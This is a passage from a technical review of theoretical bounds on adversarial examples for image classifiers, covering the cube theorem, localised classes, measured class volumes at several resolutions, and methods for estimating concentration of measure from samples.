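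4. The density of the class is at most U_c, so the class puts at most U_c times the leftover volume on safe inputs.

At most one label can take up more than half the cube, so the theorem covers every class except possibly one. The exception could matter for real networks, because almost all of the cube consists of images that look like noise. If a network labelled most of these images "frog", the theorem would not cover the frog class.

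The proof does not assume that the classifier makes errors, so the result also applies to perfect classifiers. Suppose one class is spread uniformly over the left half of the cube, another is spread uniformly over the right half, and the classifier equals the ground truth. Its risk is zero and U_c is 2, yet by the theorem at least 98% of each class lies within distance 1 of a point with the other label. Under the error-region definition, however, the same classifier has no adversarial examples, because the true label changes whenever its output does.

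So for a perfect classifier, the theorem shows that thinly spread classes cannot lie far apart. Such classes therefore cannot satisfy truth proximity, the assumption that no change within the budget alters the true label. If truth proximity held for a whole class at ε = 1, the ground truth would be a classifier with no adversarial examples for that class, and by the theorem, U_c would have to be at least 164.

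### Uniform data under the two norms

The theorem's most favourable case is U_c = 1, where the class is spread uniformly over the whole cube. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, the simplified bound then gives that at least 1 − exp(−π)/(2π), or 99.3%, of inputs are misclassified or have an adversarial example. The unsimplified bound, which uses the normal tail, gives 99.4%. A budget of 1 is small, since two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, are typically 22.6 apart.

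At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the guarantee falls to Φ(0.0786), or 53.1%. A better proof could raise this by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because letting every coordinate move by 8/255 expands the half of the cube whose first coordinate is at most 1/2 to only 0.5 + 0.0314, or 53.1% of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues report that the ℓ∞ bound is nearly tight and conclude that adversarial examples in the cube are inherently harder to guarantee under that norm.

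Most of the 53.1% comes from points that are misclassified before any perturbation. If a class covers the whole cube and the classifier gives its label to at most half of it, then at least half of the class is already misclassified. If a class fills only half the cube, U_c is 2 and a classifier could be perfect. The guarantee is then 98.8% at an ℓ2 budget of 1 but only 6.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

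More classes strengthen the bound slightly. With 1,000 labels, as in the ImageNet collection of photographs, at least one label occupies no more than a thousandth of the cube. If the class fills that region evenly, the full inequality guarantees that 23% of its inputs have an adversarial example at 8/255. So even for data as spread out as the labels allow, the theorem falls well short of showing that adversarial examples are inevitable under the norm that most experiments use.

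### How much density the theorem tolerates

Under the ℓ2 norm, the guarantee is strong as long as U_c is small. But in many dimensions, U_c is very large if a class excludes even a thin margin of each coordinate's range. If the class spans only a fraction s of each coordinate's range, it lies in a box of volume sⁿ, so U_c is at least s⁻ⁿ. The table applies the theorem to a class spread evenly over such a box in 3,072 dimensions.

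| Share of each coordinate's range in use | U_c | ℓ2 budget at which the theorem covers 99% of the class | Typical distance between two inputs of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.93 | 22.6 |
| 99% | 3 × 10¹³ | 3.2 | 22.4 |
| 90% | 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| 50% | 6 × 10⁹²⁴ | 26.0 | 11.3 |

In the last row, the attacker's budget is more than twice the distance between two images of the same class. At a budget of 1, the bound is already vacuous if every coordinate uses only 99.8% of its range.

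Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker result under a weaker assumption about the data. If a class occupies a volume of at least ½ exp(−πε²), then at least one input in the class has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε. Their paper shows attacks of ℓ2 length 10 on photographs. For ε = 10, a class of 224 × 224 images with three colour channels that is confined to a box would have to span about 99.8% of the range of every coordinate to meet this condition. Photographs are far more restricted than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

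Images may even lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, in which case they occupy no volume and U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each pixel, which gives the data volume, before applying the theorem. That makes U_c finite but rarely small. For a class of 5,000 well-separated images of CIFAR-10 size, with noise of up to 8/255 on every value, the density is so high that the bound becomes informative only at an ℓ2 budget of about 52, close to the cube's longest diagonal of 55.

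*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* lists other ways around the theorem, such as a classifier that may answer "don't know". If the classifier assigned labels only in a small region of the cube, an attacker would find it hard to produce a wrong label, but could still make the classifier useless by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

### Enlarged MNIST

The bound does not depend on n for a fixed ℓ2 budget, while the distances between images grow with √n. If U_c stayed the same, images with more pixels would therefore be easier to attack relative to their size. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 56 × 56 or 112 × 112. They replaced each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which adds no new information.

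They proved that enlarging the digits changes the best achievable robustness only in scale. If every classifier on the original digits has adversarial examples at budget ε with probability at least p, then every classifier on the enlarged digits has them at budget bε with at least that probability, and the converse also holds. In one direction, the proof builds a small-image classifier that enlarges its input and passes it to a large-image classifier. Enlargement turns a perturbation of length ε into one of length bε, so a perturbation that fools the combined classifier at ε gives one that fools the large-image classifier at bε. In the other direction, the proof builds a large-image classifier that averages each block of pixels and passes the smaller image to a small-image classifier. Averaging reduces a perturbation of length bε to one of length at most ε.

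Ordinary training did not reach this scaling, and it left networks trained on larger digits much easier to fool than those trained on the original size. Shafahi and colleagues then used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The curve of vulnerability against budget now doubled in width each time the image's side length doubled, as the result on enlargement predicts for the best classifiers. The curves also rose sharply at a critical budget. Both features led them to suspect that the adversarially trained networks operate near the fundamental limit.

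That inference is weak, because a network far from the limit would show the same doubling if it averaged each block before classifying. The cube theorem can't give the limit here either, because the pixels in each block of an enlarged digit are exactly equal, so the enlarged digits occupy no volume and U_c is infinite.

To separate the effect of dimension from that of content, Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits of 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to photographs varying more within a class, which gives them a lower U_c. They conclude that the complexity of the images explains the difference more than the number of pixels does. They call the question of inevitability "ill-posed"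 because the limit depends on the dataset, the strength of the attacker and the norm. They did not measure U_c for either dataset, and they concede that nobody can know it exactly for real images. The experiment shows that dimension alone cannot explain the difference between digits and photographs, but not how much of that difference comes from the limit and how much from the training.

### Localised classes

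If a large U_c makes the theorem's bound vacuous, a robust classifier may exist for classes that are packed densely enough. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) worked out when one exists in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They call a class "concentrated" if almost all of its probability lies in a tiny volume, which is close to the opposite of being spread thinly over the cube. This report calls such classes "localised", as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do, because the property differs from concentration of measure.

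A class with distribution q is localised, with constants C, ε and δ, if there is a set S such that

q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C exp(−nε).

Pal and colleagues scale the inputs to lie inside a ball of radius 1, leaving a gap between the data and the edge, and consider ℓ2 budgets up to about 0.1. They prove in their first theorem that robustness requires localisation. If some classifier has adversarial risk at most δ at budget ε, then at least one class is localised with the same ε and δ, with C equal to the volume of the region the classifier labels as that class. Adversarial risk here follows the corrupted-instance definition.

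The proof concerns the region A that the classifier labels k, where k is a class on which its adversarial risk is at most δ. An input from class k is safe only if everything within ε of it also lies in A. The safe inputs therefore lie in the part of A that remains after a margin of width ε is removed all round. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that this part has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of A, which is a fraction of about 10⁻³⁶ in 784 dimensions with ε = 0.1. The fraction is so small because almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its boundary.

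This condition is less demanding than it sounds. A class spread evenly over a ball of radius 0.9 inside the ball of radius 1 meets it, because the smaller ball has only 0.9ⁿ of the larger ball's volume. The condition also depends on the constant C. In 784 dimensions the ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 10⁻⁶⁵³, so with C = 1 every possible dataset would count as localised. If the K classes are equally common, the theorem extends to all of them with δ replaced by Kδ. For ten classes, this extension is trivially true once the adversarial risk reaches 10%.

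Localisation does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define a strongly localised distribution, which also requires the classes to be separated. Each class k has a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of the class's probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. They prove in their second theorem that some classifier then has adversarial risk at most δ + γ at budget ε.

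The constructed classifier returns the label k on the ε-expansion of S_k, except where this overlaps the expansion of another class's set. If an input in S_k is more than 2ε from every other set, then any point within ε of it lies in the expansion of S_k and is more than ε from the other sets, so it also receives the label k. The construction uses only the separation between the sets, so separation alone is sufficient for robustness. Small volume then follows from the first theorem.

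*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) gives an example with two classes, one uniform over a small box around the point whose coordinates are all 1, and the other uniform over a box of the same size around the point whose coordinates are all −1. The density of each class grows exponentially with n, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous. A classifier that checks whether the average coordinate is positive is robust, because an attacker has to shift the average by almost 1.

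An example from Pal and colleagues shows that high density alone gives much less protection. Class 1 surrounds a pole of the sphere out to an angular distance of 0.1, with a density that becomes infinite at the pole, and class 2 is uniform over the rest. The infinite density makes Shafahi and colleagues' corresponding bound for the sphere vacuous. But the classes touch, and class 1's distances from the pole are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. A classifier that separates the classes along their border makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but perturbations of up to 0.05 can move half of class 1 across the border, which makes the adversarial risk about 25%. Pal and colleagues found much lower risk when they also clustered class 2 around the opposite pole.

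Pal and colleagues argue that photographs are strongly localised because a small change to a picture of a dog does not produce a picture of a cat. This is truth proximity again, and they did not measure it on the distribution of natural images. They also applied their second theorem to the CIFAR-10 test set as though no other images existed, which reduces the problem to distances between differently labelled images. A later section discusses those distances. The theorem does not show how to find the sets S_k. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a setting where a robust classifier exists but learning it requires an exponential amount of data.

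### Measuring the volume of image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried in June 2026 to measure how localised image classes are and how this changes with the number of pixels. Enlarged MNIST adds pixels without adding detail, so they went the other way and shrank large photographs. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 15 kinds of vegetable seed, with 300 photographs of each.
- Food-30 has 30 kinds of dish, with 500 photographs of each.
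- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

To estimate the volume of a class, they enclosed its images in a box. They first rotated the axes to line up with the directions in which the images vary most, known as principal components, and then multiplied the ranges of the images along all n axes. From the volume they computed

λ_c = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

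The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then exp(−λ_c). A box that filled the cube would have λ_c = 0. If λ_c stays above a fixed positive value as n grows, the box's volume is exponentially small in n. These are the averages over the classes of each dataset, with the value for a box around the entire dataset in brackets.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 96 × 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
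| VegSeed | 0.80 (0.43) | 1.82 (1.35) | 2.91 (2.31) |
| Food-30 | 0.82 (0.65) | 1.53 (1.26) | 2.27 (1.86) |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 (1.17) | 2.02 (1.87) | 2.70 (2.46) |

For VegSeed, the average side of a class's box fell from 0.45 at the lowest resolution to 0.05 at the highest. Much of this shrinkage is common to all classes, since the box around the entire dataset shrank almost as fast. One would expect this if neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, whatever the picture shows. A small volume of this kind is not evidence that the classes are well separated, and that second condition is generally intractable to check, according to the paper.

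The estimates are nevertheless enough to empty the cube bound. A class inside a box of volume exp(−nλ_c) has a U_c of at least exp(nλ_c). Let γ be the mean squared error, ε²/n, which is the average squared change per pixel value. The guarantee is then at best

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ_c))/(2π√(nγ)).

In high dimensions this is negative unless πγ is close to or above λ_c. With λ_c = 0.80, γ would have to reach about 0.25, which means the attacker must change the pixel values by about half of their full range. The attacks in the same study mostly needed a γ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or changes of 0.1% to 1% of the range.

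The values of λ_c are uncertain. An n-dimensional box needs more than n images per class, or some of its sides will have length zero. At 96 × 96 pixels n is 27,648, and VegSeed has only 300 photographs of each seed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues expanded every class to at least 30,000 images by repeatedly altering each photograph through rotation, cropping, filtering and JPEG compression. They present this as a numerical device and do not claim that the altered copies represent the true class. The box therefore measures how much the alterations vary, rather than how much the seeds do, in the thousands of directions that 300 photographs cannot span.

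The boxes also may not contain the classes. Even if the 30,000 images were independent draws and the axes were fixed in advance, a new image would on average fall outside the sample's range along nearly two of the 27,648 axes. The growth of λ_c with resolution is also partly an artefact, because the directions of least variation look narrower than they are when n approaches the number of samples. For 30,000 independent Gaussian samples, this effect alone would raise λ_c by about 0.37 between the lowest and the highest resolution, compared with the measured rise of 2.11 for VegSeed. The effect may be larger for the altered copies, which are far from independent.

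These problems do little to weaken the conclusion about the bound. For the bound to cover attacks with γ = 10⁻⁴, λ_c would have to fall to about 0.0003. That would require the sides of the VegSeed boxes to be too short by a factor of 2.2 on average at 32 × 32 pixels and 18 at 96 × 96. The paper suggests that volume may shrink even faster than exponentially, but this claim depends on the exact values and is much less secure.

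### Attacks at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how vulnerability changes with resolution. They trained 192 networks on images of 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. The networks covered four architectures, each in four versions: undefended, adversarially trained, with JPEG-compressed inputs, and with denoised inputs. The researchers attacked each network with the smallest perturbations they could find and recorded the mean squared error at which the attack fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

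For the most robust network at each resolution, this error fell on all three datasets as resolution rose. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, it fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB. The paper calls this a curse of dimensionality, in which adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of pixels increases.

How far that holds depends on the measure of perturbation size. A perturbation with mean squared error γ has ℓ2 length √(nγ), so as n increases, the length can grow even while the error shrinks. The table converts the results for ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, on two of the datasets.

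| Pixels | n | Food-30, adversarially trained: γ | ℓ2 length | ResynthDB, undefended: γ | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.97 | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.29 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.71 | 1.92 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.31 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.12 | 8.21 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.13 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.22 | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 |

On Food-30, the larger images would be harder to attack with a fixed ℓ2 budget, even though the required change per pixel is smaller. On ResynthDB, the undefended network became more vulnerable by both measures. Telling image generators apart probably depends on faint traces, and the paper suggests that such weak cues amplify the effect.

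Between the smallest and largest images, the Food-30 network's γ falls by a factor of 5.6 and the ℓ2 length grows by a factor of 2.7. These changes lie between two cases suggested by the earlier results. If U_c stayed constant, the cube theorem would guarantee adversarial examples at the same ℓ2 length for every resolution, and γ would fall by a factor of 39. If extra pixels made no difference, as with enlarged MNIST, γ would stay constant and the ℓ2 length would grow by a factor of 6.25.

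A falling γ cannot come from a falling limit, at least when the small images are block averages of the large ones. By Shafahi and colleagues' averaging argument, a classifier for large images can average each block of pixels and pass the result to a classifier for small images. Averaging never increases the mean squared error of a perturbation, so the combined classifier is at least as robust, by that measure, as the one for small images. Fooling the Food-30 network for 64 × 64 images took 3.7 times the mean squared error needed to fool the network for 256 × 256 images. If the 64 × 64 network worked equally well on averaged images, adding an averaging step before it would give a more robust classifier for the large images than the network trained on them directly. The combined classifier would lose some accuracy on unperturbed images, since the low-resolution networks in the study were typically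 less accurate. The decline in γ is therefore a property of the networks that training produced, and a later section covers explanations that lie in the network.

The effect of dimension is also unclear for one of the four architectures. It uses the image encoder of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text from the web. This encoder resizes every input to 224 × 224 pixels, so the network receives the same number of values at all four resolutions. On Food-30, γ still fell by a factor of 6.5 for the undefended version. A larger network input cannot explain this fall, but the resizing step could, since the attacker controls more pixels than the encoder receives. This complication also affects one of the paper's main comparisons, because the most robust network on ResynthDB at 400 × 400 pixels was a CLIP model with JPEG compression.

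Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. If every label occupies at least a fraction V₀ of the cube, reaching a chosen label requires an additional ℓ2 distance of at most about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). For V₀ = 0.1 this distance is 0.86 for any number of dimensions n, so its contribution to the mean squared error vanishes as n grows. The extension needs the same bound on U_c as the original theorem and is also vacuous for localised classes. On Food-30, a targeted attack needed 3.6 times the mean squared error of an untargeted one at the lowest resolution and 2.6 times at the highest. On ResynthDB, the ratio fell at first and then rose to 3.9.

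Localisation undermines the cube theorem, but the paper's claim that it undermines every inevitability theorem based on concentration of measure is too broad. The theorems about error regions depend on how sets grow under the inputs' own distribution and require no minimum volume. The two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are a counterexample to the paper's claim. Each sphere has zero volume in the surrounding space and lies 0.3 from the other, yet the bound on the average distance to an error still holds on them.

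## Estimating concentration from samples

The theorems about error regions would show whether adversarial examples are inevitable for real images if we knew the concentration function h(μ, α, ε) of their distribution. There is a formula for h for Gaussian distributions, but not for handwritten digits or photographs, so researchers have to bound it using a few tens of thousands of images. Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a general method for this in 2019, and Prescott and colleagues later improved the search it relies on.

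### Two obstacles

The function h gives the smallest probability that A(ε) can have, over all sets A with probability at least α. It is hard to compute because μ is unknown, so nobody can calculate the exact probability of even a single set. Even if μ were known, no search could cover all the sets, because they can have any shape.

The natural way to avoid the first obstacle is to replace μ with the empirical distribution μ̂, which gives each of the m images in a sample probability 1/m. The probability of a set is then the share of sampled images that fall in it. But the resulting estimate can be badly wrong if the search may use any set, because a set could then consist of 5% of the sampled images and nothing else. If no other sampled image lies within ε of these, expanding the set by ε adds no sampled images, and the estimate of h is 5%.

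For a standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, with α = 0.05 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the true value of h is 25.95%. The chance that two random points lie within ℓ∞ distance 1 of each other is about 10⁻²²², so no sample anyone could collect would contain such a pair. The unrestricted search would therefore return 5%, the lowest possible value, even though the distribution is concentrated. Gilmer and colleagues rejected this kind of error region on MNIST because any single image should have almost no probability under the true distribution. Pal and colleagues similarly object to studies that compute robustness limits for a dataset's empirical distribution, since the trends may not hold for the underlying distribution.

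### Restricting the search

Mahloujifar and colleagues dealt with both obstacles by searching only a chosen family of sets G. The quantity h(μ, α, ε, G) is the smallest probability of A(ε) when A must also belong to G. It is never smaller than h(μ, α, ε), because the minimum is taken over fewer sets.

The family G has to be simple enough that a sample gives roughly the right probability for all its sets at once. A complexity penalty φ(m, δ) expresses this requirement as an upper bound on the chance that, for some set in G, the fraction of m sampled images in the set differs from its true probability by δ or more. For many families, the penalty follows from the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that sets in the family can divide in every possible way. Half-spaces in n dimensions, for example, have VC dimension n + 1.

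Let φ be a penalty for G and φ_ε a penalty for the family of all ε-expansions of sets in G. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2(φ(m, δ) + φ_ε(m, δ)),

h(μ, α − δ, ε, G) − δ ≤ h(μ̂, α, ε, G) ≤ h(μ, α + δ, ε, G) + δ.

To prove the left-hand inequality, take the set that attains the minimum on the sample. Its true probability is at least α − δ, so its expansion has true probability at least h(μ, α − δ, ε, G). The expansion's share of the sample is at most δ below its true probability, so the sample value is at least h(μ, α − δ, ε, G) − δ. The right-hand inequality follows in the same way from the set that attains the minimum under the true distribution.

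The expansions need their own penalty because a simple family of sets can have complicated expansions. Take k points spaced more than 2ε apart. For each of their 2ᵏ subsets, make a set with one point within ε of each point in the subset, and never use the same point in two sets. These sets do not overlap, so their VC dimension is 1. But their expansions pick out every subset of the k points, so the expansions have a VC dimension of at least k.

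This requirement excludes some otherwise attractive families, such as the sets that a neural network of a given size can define. Complexity penalties are known for these sets but not for their expansions. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried such sets anyway and found that the results on the images used for the search differed greatly from the results on new images.

A fixed simple family may not contain the set that grows slowest. The remedy is to let the family grow with the sample. Let G(T) be a family whose complexity increases with T, and let S_T be a sample of m(T) images. The convergence theorem has four conditions:

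1. The penalties φ for G(T), evaluated at m(T) and δ(T), have a finite sum over all T.
2. The penalties for the expansions also have a finite sum.
3. The error δ(T) tends to 0.
4. h(μ, α, ε, G(T)) tends to h(μ, α, ε), so the family eventually comes close to the best set of any shape.

If h is also continuous in α at the chosen value, then with probability 1

lim h(μ̂_{S_T}, α, ε, G(T)) = h(μ, α, ε) as T → ∞.

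The first two conditions ensure that the sample misleads the search only finitely many times as T increases. They are easier to satisfy with simple families and large samples, while the fourth is easier to satisfy with rich families. Mahloujifar and colleagues satisfy all four with samples of at least T⁴ images and two kinds of family. For the ℓ∞ norm, each set is everything outside T boxes with sides parallel to the axes (hyperrectangles). For the ℓ2 norm, each set is a union of T balls.

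The region outside a union of boxes can stand in for any error region E. The inputs that remain safe are those more than ε away from E. If we fill this safe region from the inside with boxes and then expand each box by ε in the ℓ∞ norm, the expanded boxes do not reach E, so the space outside them is a new error region that contains E. The ε-expansion of this new region stays outside the original boxes, and its probability approaches that of E(ε) as the boxes fill more of the safe region.

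### Searching with boxes and balls

The theorem concerns the best set in the family, and finding that set is a hard combinatorial problem. Both studies therefore use heuristics, which find a good set but not necessarily the best one.

With the earliest heuristic, Gilmer and colleagues cut a half-space across the first principal component of MNIST. The choice of direction matters greatly because the first 100 of the dataset's 784 components account for most of the variation. The images were an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from this half-space, which held 1% of them, but only 0.084 from one cut across a direction of low variation, which held 0.01%.

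This heuristic scores a region by its average distance from the images. Mahloujifar and colleagues instead score it by the probability of its expansion, as the definition of h requires. Their search for the ℓ∞ norm starts from the idea that errors should stay away from crowded parts of the dataset. If an error region contained an image in a dense cluster, its expansion would soon cover the whole cluster. The search therefore puts boxes around the dense clusters and places the errors outside them:

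1. For each training image, compute the distance to its 50th-nearest neighbour in the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. A small distance means that the image lies in a dense area.
2. Take the densest share q of the images and divide them into T clusters with k-means, a standard method that alternates between assigning images to the nearest centre and recomputing the centres.
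3. Around each cluster's centre, place the smallest box that covers the cluster.
4. Expand every box by ε. The error region is everything outside the expanded boxes.
5. Count the images outside the expanded boxes, which gives the risk, and the images outside the original boxes, which gives the adversarial risk.
6. If the risk is at least α, increase q, and otherwise reduce it. Halve the range of possible q each time until it is narrower than 0.005.

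Increasing q covers more images with boxes, which lowers both the risk and the adversarial risk. The search is for the value of q at which the risk is only just high enough. If the expanded boxes overlap, step 5 may count an image as vulnerable even though it lies more than ε from the error region, which can only make the estimate too high. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 with 40 boxes, computing the neighbour distances took 76 minutes on a 32-processor server, and the remaining steps took about two hours.

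For the ℓ2 norm, the search builds the error region itself from balls. Expanding a union of balls by ε adds ε to every radius, so the expansion is easy to compute. The algorithm places one ball at a time. It tries every training image as a centre with a range of radii, and counts how many new images each ball would cover before and after expansion. It keeps the ball for which the second count exceeds the first by the least.

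A quota ensures that the balls together cover enough images. With 50,000 training images, α = 0.05 and five balls, the region must contain 2,500 images, so the first ball must cover at least 500 and may cover all 2,500. Each later ball must cover at least an equal share of the images still needed. The algorithm never moves a ball after placing it. Its running time grows with the square of the number of images.

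Restricting the centres to training images excludes huge balls centred far from the data. The surface of such a ball is almost flat where it meets the data, so the ball could approximate a half-space. On the 784-dimensional Gaussian distribution with α = 0.05 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, a half-space expands to only 25.95%, while a ball centred on a typical sample expands to about 31%.

### Searching with half-spaces

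Prescott and colleagues returned to half-spaces and extended them to other norms. A half-space H contains the points x with w·x + b ≤ 0, where w is a list of n weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the coordinates and b sets the threshold. For a point outside H, the distance to H in the ℓp norm is

(w·x + b) / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the ℓ2 norm, q is 2. For the ℓ∞ norm, q is 1, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the ℓ∞ case, an attacker lowers w·x the most by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers w·x by ε‖w‖₁. The ε-expansion of the half-space w·x + b ≤ 0 is therefore another half-space, w·x + b ≤ ε‖w‖_q. The value of w·x determines whether an image is in the error region, within ε of it, or safe.

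The darkest 5% of images can serve as an example of an error region, though neither study uses this example. Each weight is 1/n, so w·x is the image's mean brightness and ‖w‖₁ is 1. An ℓ∞ change of ε therefore moves mean brightness by at most ε. The share of images this adds to the region depends on how much mean brightness varies between images. If the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10-sized image were independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25, mean brightness would have a standard deviation of only 0.0045. A budget of 8/255, or 0.031, would be about seven times that, so the expanded region would cover practically all images.

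In photographs, however, pixels tend to be bright or dark together. If every pair of values had a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of mean brightness would be 0.125, and the expansion would cover only 8.2% of images. This would be the adversarial risk of a classifier that was wrong on exactly the darkest 5%. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which can shift mean brightness by at most 0.009, the risk would be 5.8%.

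A good half-space thus needs a direction w along which the images vary widely relative to ‖w‖_q. Prescott and colleagues search for one as follows:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the training images and from it all n principal components.
2. Raise the weights of each component to a power s, keeping their signs, and rescale the result to ℓ2 length 1.
3. Set b so that a share α of the training images lies in the half-space.
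4. Use the distance formula to find the share of training images within ε of it.
5. Repeat for other powers and components, and keep the half-space with the smallest expansion.

The power matters mainly for the ℓ∞ norm. For example, if w has two coordinates, 0.8 and 0.6, then ‖w‖₁ is 1.40. Raising them to the fifth power and rescaling to unit ℓ2 norm gives 0.97 and 0.23, which reduces ‖w‖₁ to 1.20. Higher powers put more of the weight on the largest coordinate, so the search moves from a principal component towards a single pixel, giving up some variation in the data for a smaller ‖w‖₁.

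The choice of half-spaces rests on an extension of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let ν be a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and let p be at least 2. Prescott and colleagues prove that every set E satisfies

ν(E(ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ν(E)) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p).

Here Σ^(1/2) is the matrix whose square is Σ, and ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector in the ℓp norm. The proof transforms the data into a standard Gaussian distribution, which turns a budget of ε into one of at least ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p. The ordinary inequality still applies because a vector's ℓp length is never more than its ℓ2 length when p is at least 2. Half-spaces attain the bound for a standard Gaussian distribution. Prescott and colleagues show that under the ℓ2 norm, a half-space also attains it when the coordinates are correlated, if its boundary is perpendicular to the first principal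 component.

For correlated pixels under the ℓ∞ norm, the printed bound can be very loose, but a small change to the proof makes it exact. After the transformation, the ordinary inequality needs to allow only changes of a given ℓ2 length η. Such a change moves coordinate j of the original image by at most η times that coordinate's standard deviation. It follows that

ν(E(ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ν(E)) + ε/σ_max),

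where σ_max is the largest standard deviation of any coordinate. A half-space cut across that coordinate attains the bound. Suppose 784 pixels all have standard deviation σ, with a correlation of 0.25 between every pair. For α = 0.05 and ε = σ, the printed inequality guarantees an expansion of only 5.8%, but the exact value is 25.95%, the same as for independent pixels.

So for Gaussian data, the ℓ∞ search could simply choose the pixel that varies most. In the brightness illustration, an error region based on one pixel would expand to 6.4%, compared with 8.2% for the region of darkest images. Real pixel values are not Gaussian, since they lie between 0 and 1 and may cluster at either end. How much a half-space expands depends on how many images lie just beyond its threshold, so on real data a half-space in another direction may expand less.

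### Three sources of error

Suppose a search over the family G returns a set E, and the estimate of h is the share of the sample in E(ε). Prescott and colleagues split the difference between h and this estimate into three terms:

- Modelling error is h(μ, α, ε) − h(μ, α, ε, G). It arises because the best set may not belong to the family.
- Finite-sample error is h(μ, α, ε, G) − h(μ̂, α, ε, G). It arises because the sample is not the distribution.
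- Optimisation error is h(μ̂, α, ε, G) − μ̂(E(ε)). It arises because the search may miss the best set in the family.

A richer family of sets reduces the modelling error but usually increases the finite-sample error, and its many parameters make the search harder. Half-spaces are a simple family. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose more flexible shapes, which can approximate any set in the limit.

The modelling and optimisation terms are never positive, so both can only push the estimate above the true h. The finite-sample term can have either sign, but new images can help limit it. Apart from that error, any set with probability at least α gives an upper bound on h, however it was found. Subtracting that bound from one gives a lower bound on the intrinsic robustness limit. For example, if an error region holds 5% of images and its expansion holds 20%, then h is at most 20% and the limit is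 at least 80%, a bound that a better search can only raise.

Since h is never below α, it must lie between α and the measured expansion. If α is 5% and the best region found expands to 6%, then h lies between 5% and 6%, regardless of modelling and optimisation errors. If the best region expands to 90%, h could be anywhere from 5% to 90%, so the method can show that data are not concentrated but not that they are.

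### A check on Gaussian data

Prescott and colleagues tested the searches against a known answer by drawing 30,000 points from the standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions and allowing perturbations of up to 1 in ℓ∞ distance. The table gives the averages on test data.

| α | True value of h | Half-spaces: risk | Half-spaces: adversarial risk | Boxes: risk | Boxes: adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
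| 0.05 | 25.95% | 5.20% | 26.37% | 6.21% | 89.75% |
| 0.5 | 84.13% | 49.98% | 84.18% | no useful region | no useful region |

The half-space estimates are very close to the true values. The excess of 0.42 percentage points in the first row disappears after accounting for the region's size, because it holds 5.20% of the points instead of 5%, and a half-space holding exactly 5.20% would expand to 26.6%. In a separate test, the half-space estimates came within one percentage point of the true value with only about 1,000 training samples.

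The search with boxes would have suggested a limit of about 10% on robustness, when the true limit is 74%. This gap comes from the search heuristic rather than the family of boxes. If a box extends extremely far in every direction but one, the region outside it is almost exactly the best half-space, so the modelling error is practically zero. The heuristic never finds that box because it fits the smallest box around a cluster, which bounds all 784 coordinates.

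A short calculation reproduces the failure. For a cube centred on the origin to leave 5% of points outside after expansion, the expanded cube must extend 3.99 from the centre along every axis. The original cube then extends 2.99, and 89% of points fall outside it. For α = 0.5, the same calculation leaves only about one point in ten million inside the original cube, consistent with the failure to find any region whose expansion covered less than the entire sample.

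This test also shows why the half-space search needs the powers. A standard Gaussian distribution varies equally in all directions, so its principal components don't help in choosing one. For a typical direction of length 1, the absolute weights add up to about 22. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 would therefore shift the boundary by about 22 standard deviations and cover essentially all of the distribution, so only directions much closer to a coordinate axis give a useful estimate.

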